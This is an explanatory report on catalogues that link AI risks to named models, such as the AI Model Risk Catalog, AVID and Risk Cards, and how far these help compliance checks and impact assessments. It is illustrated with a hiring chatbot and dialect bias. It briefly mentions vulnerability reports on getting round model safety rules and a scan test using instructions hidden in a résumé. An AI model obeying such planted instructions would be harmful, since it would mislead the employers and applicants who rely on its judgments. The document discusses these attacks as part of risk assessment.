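# Linking AI risks to specific models for compliance checks and impact assessments

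## What does it mean to link a risk to a model?

A model-level risk catalogue is a collection of AI risks in which every entry names the model or models it applies to. Most lists of AI risks don't name models and instead describe what AI in general might do. Suppose a firm wants to screen job applications with a chatbot. It downloads a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write, and adds instructions to score each application. Before the chatbot scores a real applicant, the firm has to find out what could go wrong with that model in that use. The firm can learn from a general list that AI can discriminate, but a model-level catalogue might show that this particular model performs poorly on some dialects of English.

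*The AI Model Risk Catalog*, published in August 2025, lists 2,863 risks that Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected from the documents developers publish with their models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. They propose using it to help check whether AI systems comply with the law and assess how those systems affect people. Judging that proposal requires defining some terms and drawing a few distinctions that everyday talk of "AI risk" tends to blur.

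### Basic terms

The table applies the vocabulary to the hiring firm. It uses "provider" and "deployer" as defined in *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change either definition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained component that turns inputs into outputs, before anyone builds it into a product | The language model that the firm downloads |
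| System | The product or service that people use: one or more models plus data, instructions, software and human procedures | The screening chatbot, its scoring instructions and the recruiter who reads the scores |
| Deployed system | A system in use by a particular organisation, for a particular purpose, on particular people | The chatbot as the firm runs it on applicants for its warehouse jobs |
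| Risk | The chance of harm | The chance that qualified applicants score too low because they write in dialect |
| Harm | Damage that has happened | A qualified applicant has lost an interview for that reason |
| Incident | A reported event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm | A newspaper reports that the chatbot turned such applicants away |
| Model card | A document published with a model that describes its uses, training, performance and limitations | The page beside the download, with a warning about dialect if the developer wrote one |
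| Provider | Whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name | The company that trained the model and offers it for download |
| Deployer | An organisation or person using an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes | The hiring firm |

One organisation can hold two of these roles. If the firm builds the chatbot and puts it into service under its own name, it is both the system's provider and its deployer. The company that trained the model is still the model's provider. If the firm instead buys a finished screening tool, the vendor is the system's provider.

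The distinction between a model and a system causes more trouble. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviews academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and counts 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, against 43 of "AI model". Article 3 of the EU AI Act likewise defines an AI system and a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and fit into many systems), but not an AI model in general. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model is not a system on its own and needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become one.

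Sun and colleagues propose a working test for today's neural networks. The model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture (the plan of the computation that uses them). The system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects the parts. By this test, the firm's standing instructions to the chatbot belong to the system, however much they influence its answers. So if dialect writers rank lower because the firm told the chatbot to reward "polish", no catalogue of model risks will list the problem.

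Some definitions of a system also include people. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the guide to a public archive of reported AI incidents, counts human operators and organisational workflows as possible parts of a system. The table uses this definition because a recruiter who accepts every ranking without reading it helps determine what happens to the applicant.

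Rao and colleagues use a looser definition of risk, the chance of harm. They take it from the OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions many AI laws borrow. The EU AI Act uses a stricter definition that combines the probability of harm with its severity. A note that a model reads dialect poorly gives neither. If the model screens job applicants, for example, both depend on who applies and how a low score affects them. Under the stricter definition, many entries in a model-level catalogue therefore record a known weakness, and somebody still has to work out the risk.

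Experts also disagree about what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reported that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and it counts near misses along with actual harm. The OECD's article *Name it to tame it* uses "incident" for events that led to harm and "hazard" for events that could plausibly lead to an incident. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, and Atherton and McGregor stress that it records public allegations without judging whether they are true. An incident record is therefore evidence that somebody reported a harm, but it doesn't prove that the system caused it.

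### Three levels of risk statement

"AI can discriminate" is a statement about AI in general. Researchers produce most such statements, and the largest collections of them come from academic work. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* presents a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, with headings such as "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" and "Unequal performance across groups". A collection like this is useful for working out what to look for, but the hiring firm cannot use it to find out whether its own model discriminates.

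"This model performs worse on dialect text" is a statement about a named model. The developer is usually best placed to make it, having built the model and measured its performance. Rao and colleagues found that developers reported weaknesses with particular languages, dialects and types of input, including "texts longer than 128 tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also found warnings that could apply to any model, such as "makes mistakes".

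Outsiders who have access to a model can also test it for risks. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), for example, gave the first empirical evidence that language models show a covert prejudice against speakers of African American English. The models' open statements about African Americans did not match the associations they made with the dialect, and the prejudice affected their decisions about people. Before the study appeared in March 2024, developers filling in a model card had no published test of this problem to cite.

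*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persists, both when models compare texts and when they judge a text by itself. The paper measured how models rated the writers of tweets, so it is only an inference, though a plausible one, that applicants would get lower rankings and fewer interviews.

"Performs worse on dialect text" and "is prejudiced against people who write in dialect" are separate faults and need separate records. A model could interpret a cover letter written in dialect correctly and still rate its writer as less professional, and a test of reading accuracy would not detect this.

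"This tool rejects qualified applicants who write in dialect" is a statement about a deployed system. To make it, someone has to see the tool at work and know who the applicants are. According to Recital 93 of the EU AI Act, deployers matter because they are best placed to understand the concrete use and the people it is likely to affect, and so can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development. To know whether the statement is true, the firm using the tool still has to compare the tool's scores with an independent judgement of who was qualified, while a rejected applicant may see only the rejection.

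Evidence at one level does not automatically apply at another. The model may be weak on dialect, but if the firm uses it only to extract employment dates from CVs, that weakness may never affect who gets an interview. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that most efforts to estimate AI risks assess the system, with its tools and interfaces, rather than the stand-alone model. Their subject is catastrophic misuse and loss of control rather than recruitment, but the choice between assessing a model and assessing a system is the same, and the reason for assessing the system is similar.

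### Compliance checks and impact assessments

A compliance check goes through a law requirement by requirement and compares each one with what a firm knows about a model or system, to determine whether the requirement is met. The EU AI Act has a formal version for high-risk systems, called a conformity assessment. High-risk systems are those that the Act puts under strict duties because of their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring. The Act defines a conformity assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system fulfils the Act's requirements.

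An impact assessment is a written analysis of who a planned use could hurt, how it could hurt them, and what the organisation will do about it. The Act requires certain deployers to complete one kind, the fundamental rights impact assessment, before they use a high-risk system. According to *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm Mishcon's copy of the provision, the duty falls on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of two other types of system on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A city council that screened job applicants with a chatbot would therefore have to complete the assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same chatbot would not.

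A compliance check and an impact assessment can give different results for the same system. A firm might hold every document the law requires and still use a system that rejects good applicants. An impact assessment might also reveal a serious effect on people that no legal requirement covers.

Compliance checks and impact assessments can both use information about the model, since the firm did not train it and cannot tell from the downloaded file where it is weak. In a compliance check, the information serves as evidence. Where a law requires the firm to identify known risks, a checker can look in its file for a dated record of the dialect weakness in the version of the model the firm uses. If the weakness is public and the file contains no response to it, the checker has found a gap. In an impact assessment, the same record serves more as a lead. It narrows "AI can discriminate" to how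 many of the firm's applicants write in this dialect and what happens to their scores, which the firm must answer with its own trials.

### The proposal of Rao and colleagues

Rao and colleagues make the proposal in a few sentences addressed to policymakers. They point out that their catalogue, unlike less detailed sources, ties its risks to particular models, and conclude that this makes it "more useful for compliance checks" and for building into compliance platforms. Organisations use these platforms to track their legal duties and the evidence that they have met them. The paper is more cautious about impact assessments, saying that sharing model-specific risks in a public repository "can aid" mandatory assessments and the choice of a model. The same sentence acknowledges that many models on Hugging Face have no risk documentation.

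The paper compares the catalogue with two other sources, the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database. The catalogue's advantage over the MIT repository is clear, because the hiring firm can look up the model it downloaded. Its advantage over the incident database is less clear. Under Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide, the database's editors enter the name of the product or model involved whenever they know it, so some incident records also link to a model, and they describe what allegedly happened to someone. A firm about to adopt a model that has already caused trouble elsewhere might learn more from that description than from the developer's warning.

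This is also in some tension with another passage in the same paper, where Rao and colleagues argue that a format for risks should at least specify the situation in which harm might occur. Otherwise, they say, one entry can stand for many harms of very different severity. Many of their own entries don't meet this standard. One, for a model that makes video from text, reads only "outputs realistic faces", and they call it too vague to help anyone reduce the risk. An entry like that identifies the model but not the use, which the hiring firm would have to fill in.

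The proposal appears only in the paper's discussion section, as an argument. Rao and colleagues tested how the catalogue was made, chiefly how accurately a language model had extracted and sorted the risks. They also compared developers' concerns with those of researchers and with recorded harms. They did not match entries to legal requirements or ask compliance staff to use them. The two papers they cite alongside the claim about mandatory impact assessments date from 2024, before the catalogue came out. A direct test would not be hard to design. Two groups of compliance staff could assess the same screening tool, one with the catalogue and one without, to see which group finds more of the tool's problems.

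## How are catalogues of model-specific risks made?

Rao and colleagues built their catalogue of model risks from what developers had already written. Other groups have tested models or invited the public to report problems, and one group decided to leave out the model's name.

### From a model card to a catalogue entry

Rao and colleagues began with a copy of Hugging Face from July 2024, which held 461,181 model cards. They searched these for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found them in 14% of the cards. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates. Where several cards had the same text, the team kept only the card of the most downloaded model, which left 2,672.

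Keeping one card per text could make some models hard to look up. If the hiring firm's model is a modified version of a popular one, and the modified version's developer copied the original's warnings, the catalogue would probably list those warnings only under the original. To find them, the firm would have to know which model its own came from.

The team used GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to extract the risks. They prompted it to decide whether a section discussed risks, separate the risks from advice on reducing them, and rewrite each risk in no more than 20 words as a verb, an object and, if necessary, an explanation. A developer's sentence such as "this model may not work as well on some dialects of English" would become something like "Underperforms on some dialects of English". They also instructed GPT-4o not to write "discriminates" if the developer had reported only that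 its model worked badly in some setting.

The prompt also ruled out the word "potentially". This keeps the entries short and easy to compare, but it removes the developer's doubt. In one of the prompt's examples, "Potentially undermines the right to privacy" becomes "Undermines the right to privacy", and the condition that follows, about poorly secured data, stays the same. A compliance officer who read only the entry might think the developer was more certain than they were. GPT-4o also had to copy the exact sentences behind each risk, so the original wording should be recoverable.

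To check the extraction, the team compared GPT-4o's output with human annotations for 50 cards and found 90% agreement. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%.

Next, the team merged near-duplicates. They used a fuzzy matching score, which measures how similar two texts look on a scale up to 100, and embedding similarity, which compares lists of numbers that a program generates to represent each text's meaning. If a pair of risks scored at least 75 on fuzzy matching and above 0.85 on embedding similarity, the team kept only the longer one. This left 3,588 distinct risks.

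GPT-4o then sorted the risks into categories. Because its answers vary, it classified each risk three times, and the team kept a category only if it came up at least twice. On a set of 50 risks, GPT-4o agreed with human labels 84% of the time. The method was 83% accurate on the MIT AI Risk Repository, whose makers had already labelled its risks by hand.

Many of the disagreements involved risks that fit more than one category, but the prompt allowed only one. "Underperforms on some dialects of English" could go under "Unequal performance across groups", which counts as discrimination, or under "Lack of capability or robustness", which counts as a technical failure. If it were filed as a technical failure, the hiring firm could miss it by searching only the discrimination entries.

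Finally, two of the researchers reviewed the risks by hand. One removed overlapping entries from each subcategory, keeping the most informative, and the other checked the deletions. This cut the 3,588 risks to 2,863. They also found that fewer than 1% of the entries were in the wrong category, although GPT-4o had disagreed with people on 16% of the sample. The two figures probably differ because reviewers who see a reasonable label tend to accept it, even if they would have chosen another.

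### What the catalogue contains

Discrimination and toxicity is the largest category, with 44% of the risks. Technical failures and limitations make up another 37%, and nearly all of those concern models that aren't capable or reliable enough. Rao and colleagues attribute this pattern partly to the kinds of models on Hugging Face, 62% of which are language models. Only 9% of the risks involve inputs other than text.

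The paper lists exposure to toxic content as 8% in one place and 12% in another. The other two parts of the discrimination category are 24% and 8%, so only 12% gives the category's total of 44%.

The entries differ enormously in how much they help. The table compares two of the developers' warnings.

| | Specific warning | Vague warning |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | The model does worse on images with "jpeg artifacts", the blemishes left by file compression | The model "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly" |
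| Which models it could describe | Image models with this weakness | Almost any model |
| What a firm could test | Whether results change when it compresses the same images | Nothing in particular |
| Who could be harmed | Not stated | "Users" |

Some entries are limits on use. For example, one developer wrote that a model "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". Such entries might be among the easiest to use in a compliance check, because the checker only has to find out whether the firm is doing what the developer warned against.

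The catalogue's contents also depend on when the team copied Hugging Face. The same method produced only 474 distinct risks when applied to a copy from October 2022. From that copy to the later one, the share of risks about malicious use rose fourfold, to 4%, while the share about misinformation fell by about two-thirds. Rao and colleagues link the larger share of malicious-use risks to the growing number of models that handle images and other media as well as text.

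### How developers' warnings compare with research and incidents

Rao and colleagues compared the developers' warnings with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which collects risks described by researchers, and with the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, each entry in the repository gives the source paper, with quotations and page numbers, and labels the risk by subject and cause. The cause labels record whether a human or an AI caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The repository held 967 risks from 43 frameworks when Rao and colleagues used it.

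Contributors submit news reports to the incident database, and volunteer editors review them and group those about the same event. By January 2025, the database had 869 incidents drawn from 4,406 reports.

The table gives each category's share of the three collections. The researchers' figure for the top two categories is what remains after subtracting the other five.

| Category | Developers' warnings | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
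|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Over 44% | About 40% together with technical failures | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | Over 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

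Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both tend to overlook malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone account for 15% of incidents. They suggest that these harms are hard to foresee because they depend on how people choose to use a model. They don't think the researchers' interest in social and economic harm is misplaced, since such harm develops slowly and rarely makes the news.

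Duplicates may skew these percentages. Rao and colleagues say they counted all 37,401 risk mentions in the model cards, including duplicates, because the same risk can also appear in several research papers or news reports. But a developer who copies a card has not necessarily thought about its risks, and copies of a few popular cards could make up much of the total. The incident database also combines news reports of the same incident, which removes much of the repetition that remains in the developers' figures. The paper gives the same 44% and 37% for the catalogue, which has no duplicates, and refers to the same chart for both sets of figures, so it is hard to tell how much the duplicates matter.

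News coverage distorts the incident figures too. A journalist is more likely to write about a faked video of a politician than about software that misreads invoices. The 22% is the share of incidents in the database that involved malicious use, and it doesn't measure how often people misuse AI.

The three collections also cover different technology. The incidents Rao and colleagues cite include a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and a Google image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female chief executive. No model card on Hugging Face could be expected to predict these. Many models on Hugging Face also could not produce a faked video, so their developers may have been right not to mention fraud. A fairer test would look only at models that can generate realistic faces or voices and count how many of their cards mention fraud.

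Labelling could also explain part of the difference between researchers and incidents, because people labelled the researchers' risks and GPT-4o labelled the incidents. When the team tested GPT-4o on the researchers' risks, it wrongly put 32 of them under malicious use, about 3% of the repository. A similar error among the incidents could explain a good part of the gap, which is only about five percentage points, unless GPT-4o also missed some real cases of malicious use.

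Deliberate misuse accounts for 4% of developers' warnings and 22% of incidents, a gap too large for labelling errors of that size to explain. A firm that reads only developers' warnings will therefore find little about deliberate misuse, though the gap may not mean that developers overlook it.

### Testing the models instead

The AI Risk Database contains test results for public models, so it doesn't depend on developers to describe their models' faults. The security company Robust Intelligence launched it in March 2023 with results for more than 170,000 models, and by August reported over 260,000 models (Robust Intelligence, 2023).

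Robust Intelligence's *Introducing the AI Risk Database* (2023) describes three groups of tests. Security tests measure how a model responds to inputs altered to make it fail. Fairness tests measure how it performs for different groups of people. Operational tests use ordinary variation, such as typing errors or a photograph flipped left to right. Half of the image classifiers tested failed 38% of the tests that made simple changes to a picture. Popular models were not always better, since three classifiers with more than 250,000 downloads ranked in roughly the bottom 36% for overall risk.

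The database also scans the files that come with a model, because a downloaded file can contain code that runs on the user's computer. The early scans found dozens of collections with unsafe or vulnerable components, although every case of suspicious code was harmless or there for demonstration or research. Users can submit reports and vote on other people's. In August 2023, MITRE (2023), a US non-profit research organisation, announced that it had helped improve the database and that an open-source version was available. Researchers at Indiana University were adding scans of the code that developers used to create the models.

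A user can search the database by a code that identifies the exact version of a model. This helps the hiring firm, which needs to know whether a test applies to the file it downloaded.

The scores are harder to interpret because they are relative. A model gets a good score for passing more tests than the others, so if every model handled dialect badly, the best of them would still get a high score. Missing documentation is also a problem here, because Robust Intelligence could test a model only if its developer had named a dataset that the company could find.

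### Leaving out the model's name

Some researchers think it's a mistake to attach a risk to one model. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) proposes a set of cards that each describe one risk of language models. A card explains the risk, who could suffer what kind of harm, and what has to happen for that harm to occur. It also includes evidence of the harm and an example of a model's output.

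Their card for hate speech, for example, lists psychological harm to readers, social harm to the group under attack, and legal trouble for anyone who publishes the text without disowning it. This is close to what Rao and colleagues want from a risk format, and they cite the cards as a recent step towards one.

Derczynski and colleagues deliberately kept the cards independent of any model so that people could reuse them and compare results. They advise against naming the model behind an example, because models change quickly and the output will soon stop being typical. Rao and colleagues also incorrectly describe the cards as containing harms "tied to specific language models".

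Assessors link the cards to a specific model only when they use them. They write down the intended use and the exact version of the model, choose the cards that apply, and try to provoke each problem by hand. They record how many attempts they made and which succeeded. The resulting report covers one model in one use. The hiring firm could do this itself, though Derczynski and colleagues would want the assessors to include people who write in the relevant dialects. They also warn of a conflict of interest when a company assesses its own model.

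Catalogues can address the reasonable worry about outdated examples by including a date and the exact model version in each record. A record can still become outdated, but the reader can see that it has. If the record doesn't name the model, a firm learns no more about its own model than it would from a general list of risks.

Derczynski and colleagues also wanted people, rather than automated tests, to assess models. They argued that such tests make mistakes, work best in widely used languages, go out of date, and stop assessors from learning how a model behaves. But garak, a program that scans language models for weaknesses, now includes a set of automated tests based on the cards, though according to its documentation, not every test will be relevant to every system.

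### Collecting reports of failures

The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a US non-profit, runs the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), which accepts garak's results and reports from many other sources. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a vulnerability more broadly than is usual in computer security, including unintended failures such as bias against a demographic group.

AVID's *Database* distinguishes a report, which records one concrete occurrence with evidence, from a vulnerability, which is a failure that keeps recurring. It grades the reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

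- An issue rests on one example or a handful.
- An advisory is a qualitative judgement based on several incidents.
- A measurement includes data and a metric.
- A detection is a measurement that crosses a critical threshold or fails a statistical test.

The grades help readers tell a single bad answer from a measured rate of failure, but they don't indicate how serious the failure is. One well-documented example of a model leaking private data could matter more than a precise measurement of a minor fault.

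Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announced 277 new reports in early 2026. The database now covers only general-purpose AI, including the applications and software tools around the models. AVID has paused adding new vulnerabilities and records every new entry as a report, because experts have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is.

Many of these reports are not about models. The first 58 on the 2026 list concern security flaws in software, such as the programs developers use to build chatbots. Others describe ways of getting round a model's safety rules. The clearest model-level records are a series of garak scans of Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Each gives the date, the model and the test. One test involves instructions hidden in a résumé, so its result would be relevant to the hiring firm if it used that model.

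### Which catalogues are still up to date?

The AI Model Risk Catalog covers model cards only up to July 2024. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out cards added or revised since then. A firm choosing a model in late 2026 will therefore not find the newest models in it.

The MIT repository had more than 700 risks at its launch, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*, and now has more than 1,700. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes recent additions, including a classification of chatbot risks that draws on 135 real incidents. Some of the "researchers' risks" therefore now come from incidents too, which would make the comparison by Rao and colleagues harder to repeat. The AI Incident Database also appears to be active, since Atherton and McGregor's guide to it dates from October 2026.

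Majumdar announced AVID's relaunch with a plan to release new reports every one or two weeks. It is less clear whether the AI Risk Database is still being updated. Its front page, MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, was still online in August 2026 and promised continuous updates. But the top report was about Falcon-40b-instruct, a language model from 2023, and most of the others were about little-known models. Older reports have had longer to collect votes, so their place at the top doesn't prove that the updates have stopped.

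Risk Cards appear to be dormant in their original form. Ecosyste.ms' *Language Model Risk Cards*, a March 2025 record of the project's public files, lists the last change as May 2024.

Commercial companies continue to scan model files. For example, Palo Alto Networks' page about one model on Hugging Face, *CIRCL / vulnerability-severity-classification-roberta-base*, shows a scan from May 2026. The hiring firm can use such a scan to spot dangerous code in a download, but not to learn how the model treats dialect.

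None of the MIT repository, the incident database and AVID gives people with a recent model a current, searchable collection of what developers say about their own models. The MIT repository is up to date but isn't organised by model. The incident database includes the model only when its editors know which one was involved, and AVID's recent reports are mostly about security.

### A developer's statement, a test result and an incident

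The hiring firm might find three different kinds of evidence: a warning about dialect on its model's card, a published test of the same weakness, and a news report about an applicant whom a similar tool rejected.

The developer's warning is fairly believable, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product. The developer may also know things about the training data that outsiders can't discover. But the developer may have copied the warning from another model's card, and it probably doesn't include the size of the problem. If the card had no warning, the firm could conclude almost nothing from that, since so many developers write nothing about risks.

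A test can show how large a problem is, and other people can repeat it. A good result is also informative, unlike a model card that doesn't mention the problem. However, the result applies only to the model version and kind of text tested, which may be tweets rather than cover letters.

Of the three, only the news report is about a person who may have lost an interview. It is also the hardest to connect to the model, because the other company's instructions or its recruiter may have caused the rejection. The absence of such a report would not reassure the firm much, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected and so have nothing to tell a journalist.

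When choosing between two models, the firm should give most weight to a recent test of the exact versions it is considering. The developer's warning is most useful earlier, when the firm is deciding what to test. The incident matters more when the firm decides how much to spend on prevention, because it shows how a low score can harm an applicant.

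## How much do developers write down about their models' risks?

Most developers write nothing about their models' risks. Only about 2% of the model cards on Hugging Face contained any real information about risk when Rao and colleagues copied the site in July 2024. Popular models have better documentation, and the largest AI companies publish long reports, but these reports are hard to compare and have large gaps.

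### From 765,973 models to 2,672 texts

Each model on Hugging Face has a repository, a folder for the model's files, which can include a model card. The July 2024 copy held 765,973 repositories, of which 461,181 had a card and 64,116 had a card with a risk section. In most of those sections (52,983), the developer had left the request for details about risk in Hugging Face's standard template unanswered. Others only referred the reader to another model's card.

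That left 9,668 cards with something substantive about risks, or 2.1% of all cards and 1.3% of all repositories. The table breaks down the whole collection.

| What the repository contained | Number | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| No model card | 304,792 | 39.8% |
| A card without a risk section | 397,065 | 51.8% |
| A risk section with no risk information, usually the blank template | 54,448 | 7.1% |
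| Risk information identical to that of a more downloaded model | 6,996 | 0.9% |
| Risk information that the team kept for the catalogue | 2,672 | 0.3% |

Although 96% of risk sections were duplicates, about 86% of those duplicates were the same blank form, not warnings that developers had copied from one another. Among the sections with real content, 72% were copies.

Many developers probably publish empty risk sections without deciding to. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025) point out in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, a study of openly shared AI projects, that some tools for training models automatically create a model card and fill it with phrases such as "More information needed". If the developer never edits the card, it has a heading about risks with nothing useful under it.

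Chakraborti and colleagues removed this filler text before counting. Of the 456,545 ready-to-use models they found on Hugging Face in June 2024, 2.2% had risk documentation and 15.9% had an evaluation, a report of how well the model did on tests. The two teams used different methods on largely the same models, so their close agreement suggests the 2% figure is about right.

The figure could still be somewhat low, because developers use so many different headings that a keyword search probably misses some warnings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names in 100 Hugging Face model cards and the documents of five leading models.

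### What changed between 2022 and 2024

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) carried out the first large count in *What's documented in AI?*. They analysed 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022 and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them. Rao and colleagues searched the same cards themselves and found risk-related sections in 5,546, or 17.3%. (Their paper also gives the number as 4,546, but only 5,546 fits the percentage.) By July 2024 the share had fallen to 14%.

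The share of cards with substantive risk content fell much more steeply than the drop from 17% to 14% suggests. In 2022 it was between 13% and 16%, depending on which total is correct, because only 367 of the risk sections lacked risk information. By 2024 it was 2%. The number of cards with substantive risk content had roughly doubled, while the total number of cards had grown fourteenfold.

Rao and colleagues' counts don't fit their suggested explanation well. They speculate that newer models are often modified versions of existing ones, and that the developers reuse the original risk sections. But a card with a copied risk section still has one, so copying could not have lowered the share of cards with risk sections. Copies also fell from more than 90% of the substantive sections in 2022 to 72% in 2024.

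The spread of the blank template explains more of the change, since the number of sections without any risk information rose from 367 to 54,448. The guess could still be partly right if some developers leave the template blank because they expect users to read the original model's card.

### Which models have better documentation?

Counting repositories gives a student's weekend experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies use. Of the ready-to-use models that Chakraborti and colleagues studied, individuals contributed about 88%, and only about 5% were used in an application on Hugging Face. The hiring firm is more likely to choose a well-known model, and well-known models are better documented. Liang and colleagues found a limitations section in the cards of 39 of the 100 most downloaded models, more than twice the overall rate.

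More recently, *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards of popular models and found that 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. The sample is small and the definition is broader, so this doesn't show that popular models' cards have improved since 2022.

Limitations sections also don't always contain useful information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of these sections included a disclaimer. Across all cards, typical disclaimers were that a model was "not intended for production" or that nobody should treat its output as a medical diagnosis. Only about 30% of limitations sections covered weaknesses in the training data, and 27% covered weaknesses in the model itself. The hiring firm is therefore more likely to find a general disclaimer than a measurement of how the model handles dialect.

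Developers who test their models are more likely to document risks. Chakraborti and colleagues examined 7,092 models whose training data was public (the abstract says 7,902, apparently with two digits swapped). After adjusting for differences such as size, popularity and number of developers, they found that the odds of risk documentation were 149% higher for models with a published evaluation than for those without one.

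The paper describes models with an evaluation as "149.2% more likely" to have risk documentation, but that figure is the increase in odds, not probability. If 5% of models without an evaluation documented their risks, about 12% of otherwise similar models with one would do so. The link may exist because testing reveals faults that developers then write down, or because conscientious developers do both.

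Among 789 of these models that had competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, however, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation. The leaderboard, Hugging Face's most prominent ranking of language models, ranked models by their accuracy on six sets of questions, including school science and mathematics. Each increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) in accuracy was associated with 53% lower odds of having risk documentation. For a model with the average chance of 8.7%, that would mean a fall to about 4%.

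Chakraborti and colleagues suspect that competing for a high rank draws developers' attention away from safety. But 8.7% of 789 is only about 69 models, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and this edition of the leaderboard ended in June 2024. The finding still gives the hiring firm a reason not to assume that a top-ranked model is well documented. The study also found no significant difference for models trained on medical, legal or financial data, so the firm can't count on better documentation in these higher-stakes fields.

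A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Liang and colleagues found that the new cards were associated with a moderate increase in weekly downloads, so developers may benefit from writing them. But the employee could describe only what somebody already knew, and nobody can report a weakness, such as poor performance on a dialect, unless someone has tested for it.

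Some of the researchers behind the catalogue have also tried to make risks easier to write down. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that drafts a risk report for a model from the 2,672 unique cards and 649 incidents. The researchers asked 50 developers to make the case for using a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the drafted report to a standard model card. Such a report could help the hiring firm decide what to test. But it draws on what people have written about other models and systems, so a drafted warning about dialect would be a prediction until someone tested the model. If developers paste these drafts into their cards, anyone cataloguing those cards will need to separate predictions from observations.

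### What derived models inherit

Developers often create a model by training an existing one further on their own data, or by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. The documentation for the new model, called a derived model, is usually less detailed than the documentation for the original, called its parent.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on Hugging Face, found that derived models almost always have a model card, though it may be only a few characters long. On average, the parent model's card was about twice as long, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

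Technical information passes down much more reliably than risk information. According to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026), derived models keep an average of 98.2% of the parent's configuration keys (the named settings that software uses to run a model) and 88.4% of its tags (the labels that help people search for models). This difference is understandable because a model can run without a warning about dialect but may not run without the right settings.

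*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found model cards for 993 of the 1,000 most popular models, and observed that the cards of derived models often extend the parent model's card. But not every card clearly identifies the parent. If the hiring firm's model has a short card that doesn't name its parent, the firm may have no practical way to find the original warnings.

An inherited warning can also be wrong, because further training could have made the derived model better or worse than its parent at reading dialect. A catalogue could show the parent's risks under the derived model, which would solve part of the lookup problem, but it should label them as inherited until someone tests the derived model.

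### The largest companies' reports

Large AI companies write far more about their models' risks than most developers on Hugging Face do. For example, Mamirov and colleagues describe OpenAI's report on GPT-5 as covering biological risks, cybersecurity, deception and attempts by several outside organisations to make the model misbehave. The hiring firm would have difficulty finding out whether such a report covers dialect, and whether another company measured the same thing.

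*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, giving each company one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfied. The average score was 41, compared with 58 in 2024, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because only nine indicators stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the list of companies changed. Some companies did stop disclosing information they had shared before. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it didn't.

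Companies disclosed less about risks than about what their models can do. Twelve of the 13 published tests of their model's abilities, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability results help sell a model, while publishing risks might expose a company to lawsuits.

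Companies differ widely in how much they disclose about risk. IBM satisfied all five risk indicators, while Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI satisfied none. The average was 32%. Since companies in the same business made such different choices, commercial pressure can't fully explain why some disclose so little.

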